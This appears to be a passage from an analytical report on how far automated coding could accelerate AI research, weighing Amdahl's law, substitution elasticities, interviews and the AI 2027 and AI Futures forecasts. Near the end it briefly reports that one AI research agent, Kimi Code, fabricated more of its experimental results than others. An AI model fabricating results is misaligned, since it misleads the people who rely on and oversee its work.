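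The second specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the company's largest training runs. That number is research compute divided by training compute, so it stays flat if both grow equally fast. This adds the term (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) to the equation. The estimated elasticity then fell to −0.10. In theory, an elasticity cannot be below zero, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

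The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Throughout the decade, a shrinking share of research spending went to staff. In the first specification, companies therefore seem to have shifted spending to compute as it became cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. In the second, they spent a growing share of their budgets on near-frontier experiments even as these became more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

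Several of the robustness checks changed the numbers considerably:

| Data used | Elasticity, labour and compute | Elasticity, labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Alternative compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases. But with a different way of pricing compute, even the first specification gives an elasticity of 0.89. An elasticity below one suggests a ceiling, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value of one.

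Neither estimate is a good basis for a forecast. Whitfill and Wu think the first specification has the better data, but they note that if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, and it changed a great deal. The second has a serious problem because they lacked direct data on research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that R&D other than final runs used about nine times as much compute as the final runs. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. A fixed ratio also means, as they acknowledge, that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate of σ depends entirely on how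 headcount changed with prices.

### From labour to R&D speedup

Greenblatt, who had debated Amdahl's law with Newman, has proposed a rule of thumb that falls between these two results:

R&D speedup = labour acceleration<sup>0.55</sup> × compute growth<sup>0.45</sup>

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, relayed the rule in a 2026 note on AI's effect on researchers. The rule is a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard economic formula for an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. Each exponent measures how strongly progress responds to an input, so 1 percent more labour makes progress about 0.55 percent faster. Kwa treats labour acceleration and researcher uplift as the same thing.

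If compute stays constant, the second factor is 1. Doubling labour then speeds up progress by a factor of 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46. Doubling the pace of progress takes 2<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or about 3.5, times as much labour, and increasing it tenfold takes about 66 times as much. The pace has no upper limit under this rule, but each further doubling requires adding more labour than the last.

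This relationship between researcher uplift and R&D speedup can be combined with the Amdahl ceilings for coding. If coding was half of researchers' work and now took no time, researcher uplift would be at most 2, and the R&D speedup at most 1.46. If coding was 90 percent of the work, the uplift could reach 10 and the R&D speedup about 3.5.

Kwa estimates that, in practice, compute triples each year. By the same rule, this makes progress about 1.6 times faster, a larger gain than doubling labour would bring. The gain does not count towards AI's contribution, because the company would have bought the chips anyway.

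The evidence for these exponents is weaker than their two decimal places suggest. Kwa gives no derivation and describes 0.45 only as compute's share of research input. In a Cobb-Douglas function, a company that minimises its costs divides its budget in proportion to the exponents, so one that spends more on research compute than on researchers should have a compute exponent above 0.5. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a rougher argument to reach an even split. Companies pay a lot for top researchers, and the researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be the only bottleneck. If labour's exponent were 0.4, doubling labour would make research 1.3 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research would take 5.7 times the labour. At 0.7, the figures would be 1.6 and 2.7.

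The assumed elasticity of one is also open to dispute. Economists' estimates for labour and capital in other industries correspond to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87. Davidson converts such numbers into a maximum speed for AI progress with unlimited labour and today's compute. The last column below gives his figures, and the others follow from the same formula, assuming labour and compute start out equally important.

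| Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 900 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 (close to US manufacturing) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 30 | No limit |

The choice of elasticity hardly matters if AI only codes and doubles what researchers get done, but it changes the estimated speed-up by a factor of 15 if AI replaces researchers entirely and labour grows 900-fold. The gain from coding would disappear only if the elasticity were far below those in the table, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

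### AI workers need chips too

These calculations hold experiment compute constant while AI labour grows, but AI workers also run on chips. AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder allows for this by limiting the agents to 5 percent of the company's compute. A company that used much more of its compute to run agents would have to run fewer experiments.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models only the chips that run AI workers. In 49 percent of its simulations, AI keeps accelerating its own improvement with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, and that his model cannot show whether a shortage of experiment compute would prevent the acceleration. The figure is too high if experiments are a serious constraint.

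Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work AI does per unit of compute. He notes that Cunningham and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction, but they focus on measuring how strongly overall research output responds, whereas he derives the responses from assumptions about individual tasks. Measuring the response directly requires fewer assumptions, but Tadepalli thinks his approach makes better use of historical data. He leaves the question of how a company should divide its chips between AI workers, experiments and training for later research.

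### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The copies would run on separate chips, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

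Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for compute, so extra labour would not help enormously. All five still expected some acceleration. The table converts their answers into multiples. The last two columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | If no experiment had bugs | If experiments were as small as possible |
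|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | More than from removing bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | Very large |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

The researchers' answers span more than a factor of ten, and they disagreed on whether the speedup would grow or fade. The first and fifth researchers expected it to grow over time. The fourth expected it to fade, with three years of progress taking less than four months but ten years of progress taking three or four years. Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

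Greenblatt's rule gives 6.5 for the 30-fold increase in speed alone, roughly in the middle of these answers. For the full 900, it gives 42, twice the highest answer. The interviewees evidently thought that extra copies would add much less than extra speed, or that compute would be a tighter limit than the rule implies. One of them said the copies might create work for each other, for example by needing to review each other's code.

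The researchers suggested several ways to get more out of the same compute. AI staff could watch every run and stop hopeless ones early, read the whole research literature, and avoid experiments that work but answer the wrong question. They could also do more work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning (adapting a finished model to a special purpose) or writing better software around a model. One researcher thought experiments vary so much in value that choosing only the best would help a lot. Another replied that competent people already choose close to optimally.

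Much of this takes research judgement, which a superhuman coder may not have. It would most clearly help with small experiments, since interviewees said that writing the code for these usually takes longer than running it. Large experiments would gain less, because teams find most bugs at small scale before they start the expensive run.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Davidson doubts that compute is as tight a limit as estimates from other industries imply. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold increase. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He finds it implausible that the maximum speed is below ten times today's pace, because AI labour could shrink experiments, design them better and optimise every layer of the software. A washing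 machine factory has no good equivalent of these options. His best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

He also argues that compute matters only because researchers need it to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In a report that Davidson co-wrote, Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company could run eight times as many such experiments after two years without buying more chips. It could also use the savings to shorten its runs, which would ease the limit on time.

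Whether more efficient algorithms ease the compute limit depends on which experiments matter. If researchers learn mainly from near-frontier experiments, efficiency doesn't help, because the frontier model uses the better algorithms too. As Whitfill and Wu point out, the ratio of research compute to training compute stays the same. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a hard limit, though the number of researchers also grew rapidly in that period and may have made up for part of the shortage. A commenter added that a single company could have kept up its own experiments, since it could still spend half as much compute on research as on its main model and run 500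 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size.

The other way around the problem is to learn from much smaller models. Some methods, however, work only at scale. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on small models could have dropped one of the field's most useful techniques. The researcher thought that choosing the scale of experiments carefully could partly solve this. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better extrapolation from small runs multiplies the number of useful experiments, but they assume that AI will be no better at extrapolating than people are. If AI did get better at it, their second specification would be too pessimistic. Coding skill alone would not be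 enough for that, because extrapolating also requires judging whether a small result will hold at full size.

Greenblatt raised a more basic objection in the comments on Davidson's essay. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and labour by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become nearly useless long ago. Another commenter replied that chips had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would use more of them per researcher anyway. Davidson found Greenblatt's point convincing against a limit on raw compute, but less convincing against a limit on near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

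Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guessed that it would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better labour to stop at exactly the level of today's researchers. Davidson called this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, though a defender could insist that the slow company would have no use for more compute.

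He is less worried about how long runs take, which Greenblatt's argument about quantities of compute does not address, but he agrees that it will slow progress to some extent. Overall, he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, without any new hardware, AI software could improve as much in one year as it would from a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. That estimate assumes full automation of research, and he describes the essay as "thrown together quickly".

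Davidson argues that extra labour becomes more useful once work is reorganised around it, and he thinks fast AI workers could reorganise AI research within days or weeks. If a factory doubles its staff without buying machines, output rises little at first because the newcomers get in everyone's way. In time, managers find arrangements that make better use of the extra people. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is one reason labour and capital look like poor substitutes over a year but better ones over decades. If only coding is automated, people will have to reorganise research themselves, at human speed.

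## The view that research can be reorganised around fast coding

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks. People who expect more from automated coding think that researchers would change the list. Once code took almost no effort to write, they would run different experiments, use their processors differently, and take on projects that nobody would have programmed by hand. If so, a limit on the speedup calculated from today's projects would be too low.

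### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

Computer engineers had this argument long before AI could write code. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. The three test programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of their work was serial, meaning that extra processors could not share it. For serial shares of this size, Amdahl's formula predicts that 1,024 processors will run a program roughly 110 to 200 times as fast as one. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

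The Sandia team had used larger problems as it added processors. Gustafson argued that hardly anyone keeps the problem size fixed outside academic studies. When engineers get a faster machine, they choose a finer grid or simulate more time steps, until the program again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the number of processors, while serial jobs such as loading the program stay roughly constant. He therefore proposed holding the running time fixed and asking how long a single processor would have needed for the larger problem. His colleague E. Barsis supplied the formula, now known as Gustafson's law.

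Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are consistent with each other. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that they are identical and that the dispute rested on misunderstandings. If a researcher with a tool that makes coding 30 times faster still spends half of all working hours on code, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 15.5. Without the tool, coding would have taken 97 percent of the time needed for the same work, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives 15.5. But nobody would have started a project with that much programming without the tool, so no survey of how researchers spend their time would have found that share.

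The larger figure matters for research only if two conditions hold. The first is that the extra work is worth doing. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from the same month as Gustafson's paper, warned against confusing more work with a larger problem. In a three-dimensional simulation, halving the grid spacing takes eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, so a machine that does 1,024 times the work makes the grid only about 5.7 times finer. Thirty times as much research code could likewise produce far less than 30 times as much knowledge.

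The other condition is harder to meet because the non-coding part of research tends to grow with the number of experiments, whereas loading a program takes the same time however fine the grid is. Somebody has to interpret each result, and each run needs processors. If every extra experiment added its full share of this work, the speedup would again be the 1.9 times given by Amdahl's law. Reorganising research helps only if people find uses for code that add little other work or reduce it.

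### Four uses for cheap code

Several such uses are plausible, and some of them shorten the very steps that Amdahl's formula treats as untouched.

Researchers could run more ablations and small tests. An ablation removes one component of a system to find out whether that component matters. Suppose a new attention mechanism has eight parts and each ablation takes an afternoon to program. A busy researcher might test two parts, but an AI coder could prepare ablations for all eight. If each ablation needs a hundredth of the compute of a full-size run, all eight together would use 8 percent as much compute as one full-size run. The researcher would then know which parts to keep before asking for a large share of the cluster. This works only for findings that carry over to larger models.

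Better-tested code would also mean fewer wasted runs. AI 2027's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, expect superhuman coders to check every experiment, including small ones, for bugs before it starts, and to watch the runs. They write that even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. An agent monitoring a run could fix a fault within minutes, or stop the run once the answer was clear.

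Faster kernels would let researchers run more experiments on the same processors. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the chip. Engineers can spend weeks tuning one, so they do it only for operations that will run many times. Automated coding would make it worthwhile to tune the code for an experiment that runs once. Anthropic's test, in which Claude made a small training program 52 times faster, suggests that AI is already good at this kind of work. Production code leaves much less room for improvement because experts have already optimised it.

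A hypothetical company has enough processors to run 365 ten-day tests a year, but bugs spoil a tenth of them, leaving about 330 usable results. AI coders then remove the bugs, tune the code so that a full run takes eight days, and stop a third of the runs after 40 percent of their length, when the outcome is already clear. The average test now takes 6.4 days, so the same chips produce about 570 usable results, 1.7 times as many as before. This gain comes entirely from using less cluster time per result, so a calculation based on coding's share of working hours would miss it.

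Finally, some experiments have never been built because they take too much work. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention complicated scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Scaffolds need a lot of code but little compute. Superhuman coders could also build richer and more varied training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. The forecasters concede that this would not improve anyone's scientific understanding, but it would make the next model more capable.

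### How AI 2027 arrived at a factor of five

AI 2027's forecast that a superhuman coder would make research five times as fast depends on gains from reorganising research. Without those gains, Amdahl's formula gives a fivefold speedup from coding 30 times faster only if coding is about 83 percent of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed coding would be about 100 times faster, to allow for the number of copies and their skill, but this lowers the required share only to 81 percent. Even if coding took no time, the required share would be 80 percent. If coding is half the work and becomes 30 times faster, the formula gives a speedup of 1.9, and reorganising research has to supply a further factor of about 2.6.

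The forecasters did not start from a coding share. They accepted that waiting for runs, discussing results and choosing the next experiment would become bottlenecks, and then guessed how much a company could gain in other ways:

| Change made possible by superhuman coders | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation: all compute goes to the most important project for a time | 1.5 to 3 |
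| Smaller experiments where possible, and more research that needs little compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste: fewer bugs, early stopping, better use of processors | 1.2 to 2 |
| More elaborate experiments, such as testing several variables at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity: identical AI coders share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |
| All combined | 5.8 (90% interval 3.4 to 10) |

The combined figure is the product of the rows, which is about 5.8 when each factor is at the geometric midpoint of its range. It would be 1.9 if every factor were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor were at the top.

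Of the ideas listed, flexible prioritisation contributes the most. Suppose five teams each have 20 percent of a company's experiment compute. Today, giving all of it to the best team would make that team perhaps 1.5 times as fast, because the processors would sit idle or do minor work while its members wrote code. With instant coding, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended, and it might go five times as fast.

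But the other four teams would run nothing in the meantime. If all five projects were equally valuable, the company would gain nothing by concentrating its compute. It gains a factor of 1.5 to 3 only if the favoured project is worth 1.5 to 3 times as much as the average one and managers know which project that is. Picking it takes research judgement, which the superhuman coder need not have. The gain also depends on runs finishing sooner when they get more processors, and some will not. Without this row, the other four rows multiply to about 2.8.

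Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted their estimated speedup of 5.8 in both directions. It was too low because they had ignored any help a superhuman coder would give with choosing experiments. But the same method gave a speedup of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they found implausible. They settled on 5 and called it "just a guess".

Other evidence also suggests that multiplying factors this way gives too high an estimate. Forethought's five interviewees estimated both the overall speedup and the gains from particular improvements, such as bug-free experiments. According to AI 2027, their overall answers average about 5 on a ratio scale, while the separate gains multiply to an average of 14. The gains probably overlap, since a company that stops bad runs early has less to gain from preventing them. If the superhuman coder's factors overlap to the same degree, 5.8 shrinks to about 2.

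AI 2027's later multipliers rest on different reasoning:

- **Superhuman AI researcher, 25.** One estimate starts with a staff that thinks 30 times as fast on fixed compute, which informal polls suggested would speed up progress about sevenfold. Allowing for more copies, for top-level skill and for lost diversity brings this to 26. The other adjusts the interviewees' overall answers and arrives at 24.
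- **Superintelligent AI researcher, 250.** Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight acquaintances who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 for all skills and 3.25 for research judgement alone. The forecasters counted this milestone as two more such steps in judgement, or roughly a factor of ten.
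- **Artificial superintelligence, 2,000.** They assumed a further factor of eight.

The jump from 5 to 2,000 therefore comes from better judgement and from automating the rest of the job, and further increases in coding speed add almost nothing.

All these multipliers measure software progress with training compute held fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to growth in training compute, which faster coding doesn't change. If that half continues at its old pace while the software half goes five times as fast, overall AI progress goes three times as fast.

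### Better experiments and slow implementation

The forecasters also answered the objection from Amdahl's law. They imagined an AI that is far better than people at selecting experiments but worse at implementing them. In their example, implementation takes half of researchers' time and does not get faster, so by Amdahl's law, speeding up everything else could at most double the pace. Yet progress could more than double if the AI chose much better experiments.

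The arithmetic is correct. Suppose a team spends half its time choosing experiments and completes ten a month, each worth one unit of progress. If the AI only made choosing faster, the team could complete at most 20. If it picked experiments worth four units each, the same ten would produce 40 units, a fourfold gain with no time saved. Amdahl's formula accounts for how long tasks take but not for how good the results are. The example doesn't show whether experiments worth four times as much exist, or whether anyone can recognise them beforehand. The survey answer of 3.25 suggests that researchers at leading companies think judgement varies a lot, though it comes from eight of the forecasters' friends.

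Newman replied in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the example treats progress as the product of two factors, the speed of implementation and the quality of choices, so a large enough gain in one can make up for any weakness in the other. He thought real research involves too many different activities to be a simple product, and that some bottlenecks have no substitute. For instance, a company could not learn from brilliant experiments in model architecture whether its model's legal advice had improved. In the comments, he allowed that good choices could partly compensate for slow coding.

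Newman's other objection, that AI will probably learn to choose experiments only long after it can implement them, matters most for coding. The forecasters' imagined AI has excellent judgement and poor coding skills, while a superhuman coder has the reverse. Their example shows that better judgement can overcome the limit set by slow implementation, but it gives no reason to think that faster implementation can overcome the limit set by ordinary judgement. If the forecasters had swapped the two skills, their example would have described a team that gets its code immediately but still chooses experiments worth one unit each.

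Fast coding can make up for some missing judgement by letting researchers try more ideas. Newman himself noted that speed and scale can improve quality where someone can generate many candidates and reliably identify the best. A team unsure which of ten attention mechanisms is best could build and test them all. The returns diminish quickly, however. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. Every candidate also needs a run, so this strategy uses more compute just as compute is becoming scarce.

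### The AI Futures model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have since replaced the list of guesses with an explicit model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It separates coding from research judgement and adds experiment compute, which the AI 2027 timelines model had left out. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Unlike the superhuman coder, it does not have to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

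The calculation starts with the combined coding labour of humans and AI. Different coding tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about a third, so a company with AI help on most of its coding is still held back by the rest. Adding coders in parallel also brings diminishing returns. By default, the model takes the square root of coding labour, so 100 times as many coders count the same as the original number working ten times as fast.

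Coding labour and experiment compute then combine into experiment throughput, roughly the rate at which a company gets useful experiments done:

throughput = (*a* × *C*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*) × *L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *C* is experiment compute and *L* is coding labour, both after diminishing returns, and *a* is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how well one input replaces the other. Its median value of −0.155 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. If the elasticity were exactly one, the formula would become a Cobb-Douglas function, the kind that METR (2026) used to convert extra code into researcher uplift. When the elasticity is below one, there is a ceiling on the gains from adding coding labour alone, because with unlimited coding labour the second term vanishes and the result depends only on compute.

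That ceiling is very uncertain. The forecasters' 90 percent interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201. The table applies the throughput formula to both ends of the interval and to 20, which is about their geometric mean. The table keeps ρ at its median, whereas the actual simulations vary ρ too.

| Ceiling with unlimited coding labour | Coding labour × 10 | Coding labour × 900 | Coding labour × 1 million |
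|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 201 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 19 |

Even if the ceiling on the speedup is high, no realistic amount of coding labour brings a company close to it. A 900-fold increase, the output of AI 2027's superhuman coder, speeds up experiments by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4 if the whole increase is treated as extra coders working in parallel. Treating a factor of 30 as pure speed instead, to which the square root does not apply, raises the middle figure from 2.9 to 4.3. AI 2027's guess of 5 is then still possible but high.

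In the equations, a company's rate of progress is proportional to its throughput times its average research judgement, so they include the effect shown in the experiment-selection example. The median researcher has a judgement of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI systems replace the researchers whose judgement they surpass, which raises the average slowly at first and faster once they surpass nearly everyone. If average judgement doubles while throughput rises 2.9-fold, progress goes 5.8 times as fast. A system that only codes does not change average judgement.

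The new model also accounts for the fact that each improvement in software efficiency makes the next one harder to find, so a lasting doubling of research output raises the growth rate only temporarily. AI 2027's timelines had wrongly assumed that it would double the growth rate for good. Suppose research effort would have doubled every year anyway, and automated coding multiplies it by five once. Software progress is five times as fast at first, but the company's lead over where it would otherwise have been eventually levels off at about 2.3 years, because a factor of five is about 2.3 doublings. To keep accelerating, the company needs something that keeps improving. AI Futures Project expects this to be research judgement, and writes that further coding automation matters "less and less" as experiment compute runs short.

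With median parameters, these changes moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters attribute about two of the five added years to smaller speedups from AI before that point, and about one to including experiment compute. They had been among the best-known proponents of a loose cap on the speedup from automating coding, and modelling the process in detail made them more cautious.

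Their model may be too cautious in not letting a company with abundant labour move to research that needs less compute, the main reorganisation that Gustafson's argument would suggest. Lifland allows for this outside the model. Partly for this reason, he raised his probability that superintelligence follows an Automated Coder within a year from 26 to 30 percent, and within three years from 43 to 60 percent. His other main reason is the automation of chip production and the wider economy, which he says accounts for much of the change.

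It is also unclear whether coding and judgement are separate skills. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats them as one, so it predicts when automation will arrive but not how fast progress would be afterwards. If the two improve together, companies may never work for long with an AI that codes perfectly but has mediocre judgement. The gain from automating coding alone would then be useful in calculations but hard to observe in a real company.

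### A ceiling that rises

Tadepalli makes the list of human tasks itself change over time. In his model, AI can perform some share of research tasks, people have to do the rest, and the human-only share shrinks as AI becomes more capable. At any moment there is a limit on how much faster research could go if AI labour were unlimited:

ceiling = (1 / human-only share)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, so that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, this is exactly Amdahl's ceiling. (The elasticity of 0.5 that reproduces Amdahl's formula elsewhere assumes that people stay at their old tasks, while Tadepalli lets them move to the tasks that AI cannot do.) His baseline for σ is 0.61, which makes the limit much looser.

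He estimates how fast the human-only share shrinks from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. He combines this with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Starting from a half-automated job, his formula gives:

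| | Human-only share | Ceiling, σ = 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| After one doubling of the horizon | 20% | 5 | About 60 |
| After two doublings | 8% | About 12 | Over 600 |

The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software and the rest to more compute, so if compute stayed fixed, each doubling would take more than twice as long. Even so, a ceiling calculated from today's division of labour could be out of date within a year.

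A higher ceiling does not alone speed up research. The AI workers run on a fixed stock of chips, and total research capacity cannot exceed human and AI labour added together. If the chips supply as much labour as the human staff, automating half of the tasks doubles research capacity. Automating 90 percent still only doubles it, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. With ten times as much AI labour, automating half of the tasks multiplies capacity by 4.3, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by 11. So AI also has to become more efficient, by doing more work on each chip. Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of his simulations, all of which leave out experiment compute.

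Ranking tasks by length is another weak point. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Choosing which idea to pursue may take a senior researcher ten minutes, and Owen's interviewees considered such planning quick but very hard to automate. If the last human tasks are short and difficult, a longer time horizon does little to predict when AI will take them over. The ceiling also rises only because AI moves beyond code into design, analysis and planning. For a system that never moves beyond code, the human-only share stays the same, and the remaining question is how large that share was before AI arrived.

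## How much of AI research is coding

Published estimates of the share of AI research that is coding range from about a tenth to more than 60 percent. By Amdahl's formula, the maximum speedup from automating coding alone therefore ranges from 1.1 times to at least 2.5 times. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people count as coding and what total they measure it against.

### Hours, days and dollars

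Suppose a researcher takes two working weeks to find out whether removing near-duplicate web pages from the training data improves a model. The researcher plans the comparison on the first Monday, then spends Tuesday to Friday writing and debugging the code that finds the duplicates and feeds the cleaned data to the training system. The training run uses 100 processors for 72 hours, from the second Monday morning to Thursday morning. During those three days, the researcher spends four working hours checking on the run and the other 20 on a different project. The researcher spends Thursday and Friday interpreting the results and writing them up.

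Coding took 32 of the 60 hours that the researcher spent on this project, but only four of its ten working days. If the researcher's time costs $200 an hour and each processor costs $2.50 an hour, labour costs $12,000 and compute costs $18,000. Coding accounts for $6,400 of the $30,000 total.

| Measured against | Coding | Total | Coding share | Ceiling if coding were free | What the ceiling limits |
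|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 32 hours | 60 hours | 53% | 2.1 | Projects per researcher |
| Calendar time | 4 days | 10 days | 40% | 1.7 | How soon this project ends |
| Spending | $6,400 | $30,000 | 21% | 1.3 | Projects per dollar |

Estimating researcher uplift requires coding's share of labour hours, which depends on what the researcher does during the run. If the researcher had waited for it to finish, the project would have taken 80 hours of their time, and coding's share would have been 40 percent, the same as its share of calendar time. Because the researcher started other work instead, coding's share rose to 53 percent, though the amount of coding was the same. To get the full 2.1-fold gain, the researcher would have to keep more projects going at once, and the cluster would have to supply 2.1 times as many runs.

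The calendar share counts only coding on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the project ends. If a colleague had written the plotting scripts while the model was training, those hours would have added labour without making the project longer. The share also depends on scheduling. If the researcher had started the run on Friday evening, most of it would have fallen on the weekend. The project would then have taken eight working days instead of ten, and coding's calendar share would have been 50 percent.

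Coding's share of spending shrinks as experiments grow, and would fall to about 3 percent with ten times as many processors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies track the share of their R&D spending that goes on compute, since a rise could be a sign of automation. Coding can still cause significant delay when it is a small share of spending, because an experiment can't start until its code works.

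Timings of AI agents that carry out whole research projects show how much elapsed time can differ from labour. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that three agents all spent most of their time on the experiment stage, but its timings do not separate coding from running the experiments. Claude Code took 13.0 hours, OpenAI's Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. Kimi Code's shorter time does not only reflect efficiency, since it also fabricated more of its results and left part of its compute budget unused.

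### Eight interviews from 2024

The most detailed accounts of how AI researchers spent their time before coding agents were widely used come from eight interviews that Owen conducted for Epoch AI. Each lasted about an hour and began with the participant describing a typical day. Three participants worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one worked at a start-up. Half had experience developing large language models.

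Participants said that planning was quick and engineering was slow. Owen could not estimate how long planning took, because it overlapped with reading other people's work and designing experiments. One participant said that a fairly complex training method would probably need five rounds of debugging. Participants also described analysis, such as searching a model's wrong answers for a common cause, but Owen does not estimate how long it took.

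Participants gave their few numerical estimates when Owen showed them a test task for AI agents, which was to add sparse attention to an existing model, fine-tune the model and evaluate it. One participant, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, said that an AI able to do such work would automate 60 percent of their time. Another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Saving three days in three months would be about 5 percent. Five of the eight participants leaned towards the high answer and three towards the low one.

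Both answers only approximate coding's share of the work, because the task includes running and evaluating the model and leaves out other kinds of coding. The participant who gave the low answer also thought that writing code by hand is part of doing original research, because it forces the researcher to notice every decision and remember it when something goes wrong. If so, researchers do some of their thinking while they code, and would have to do it at another time if an AI wrote the code. Automating coding would then save less time on new kinds of work than coding's share suggests.

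Owen's two accounts of the interviews differ slightly on seniority. The shorter one, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), describes engineering and debugging as a core part of the work for all eight participants, even as they became more senior. In the full report, Owen says this of most participants and adds that the more senior ones spent less time on engineering and debugging as they began managing others.

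Since then, some people at these companies have stopped writing code themselves. According to Fortune (2026), the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said he had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon also reported no longer writing any code. But people still have to tell the agents what to do and check the results. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months. These users do many kinds of work, so the figures are only a rough guide to AI research.

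### From 11 percent to over 60

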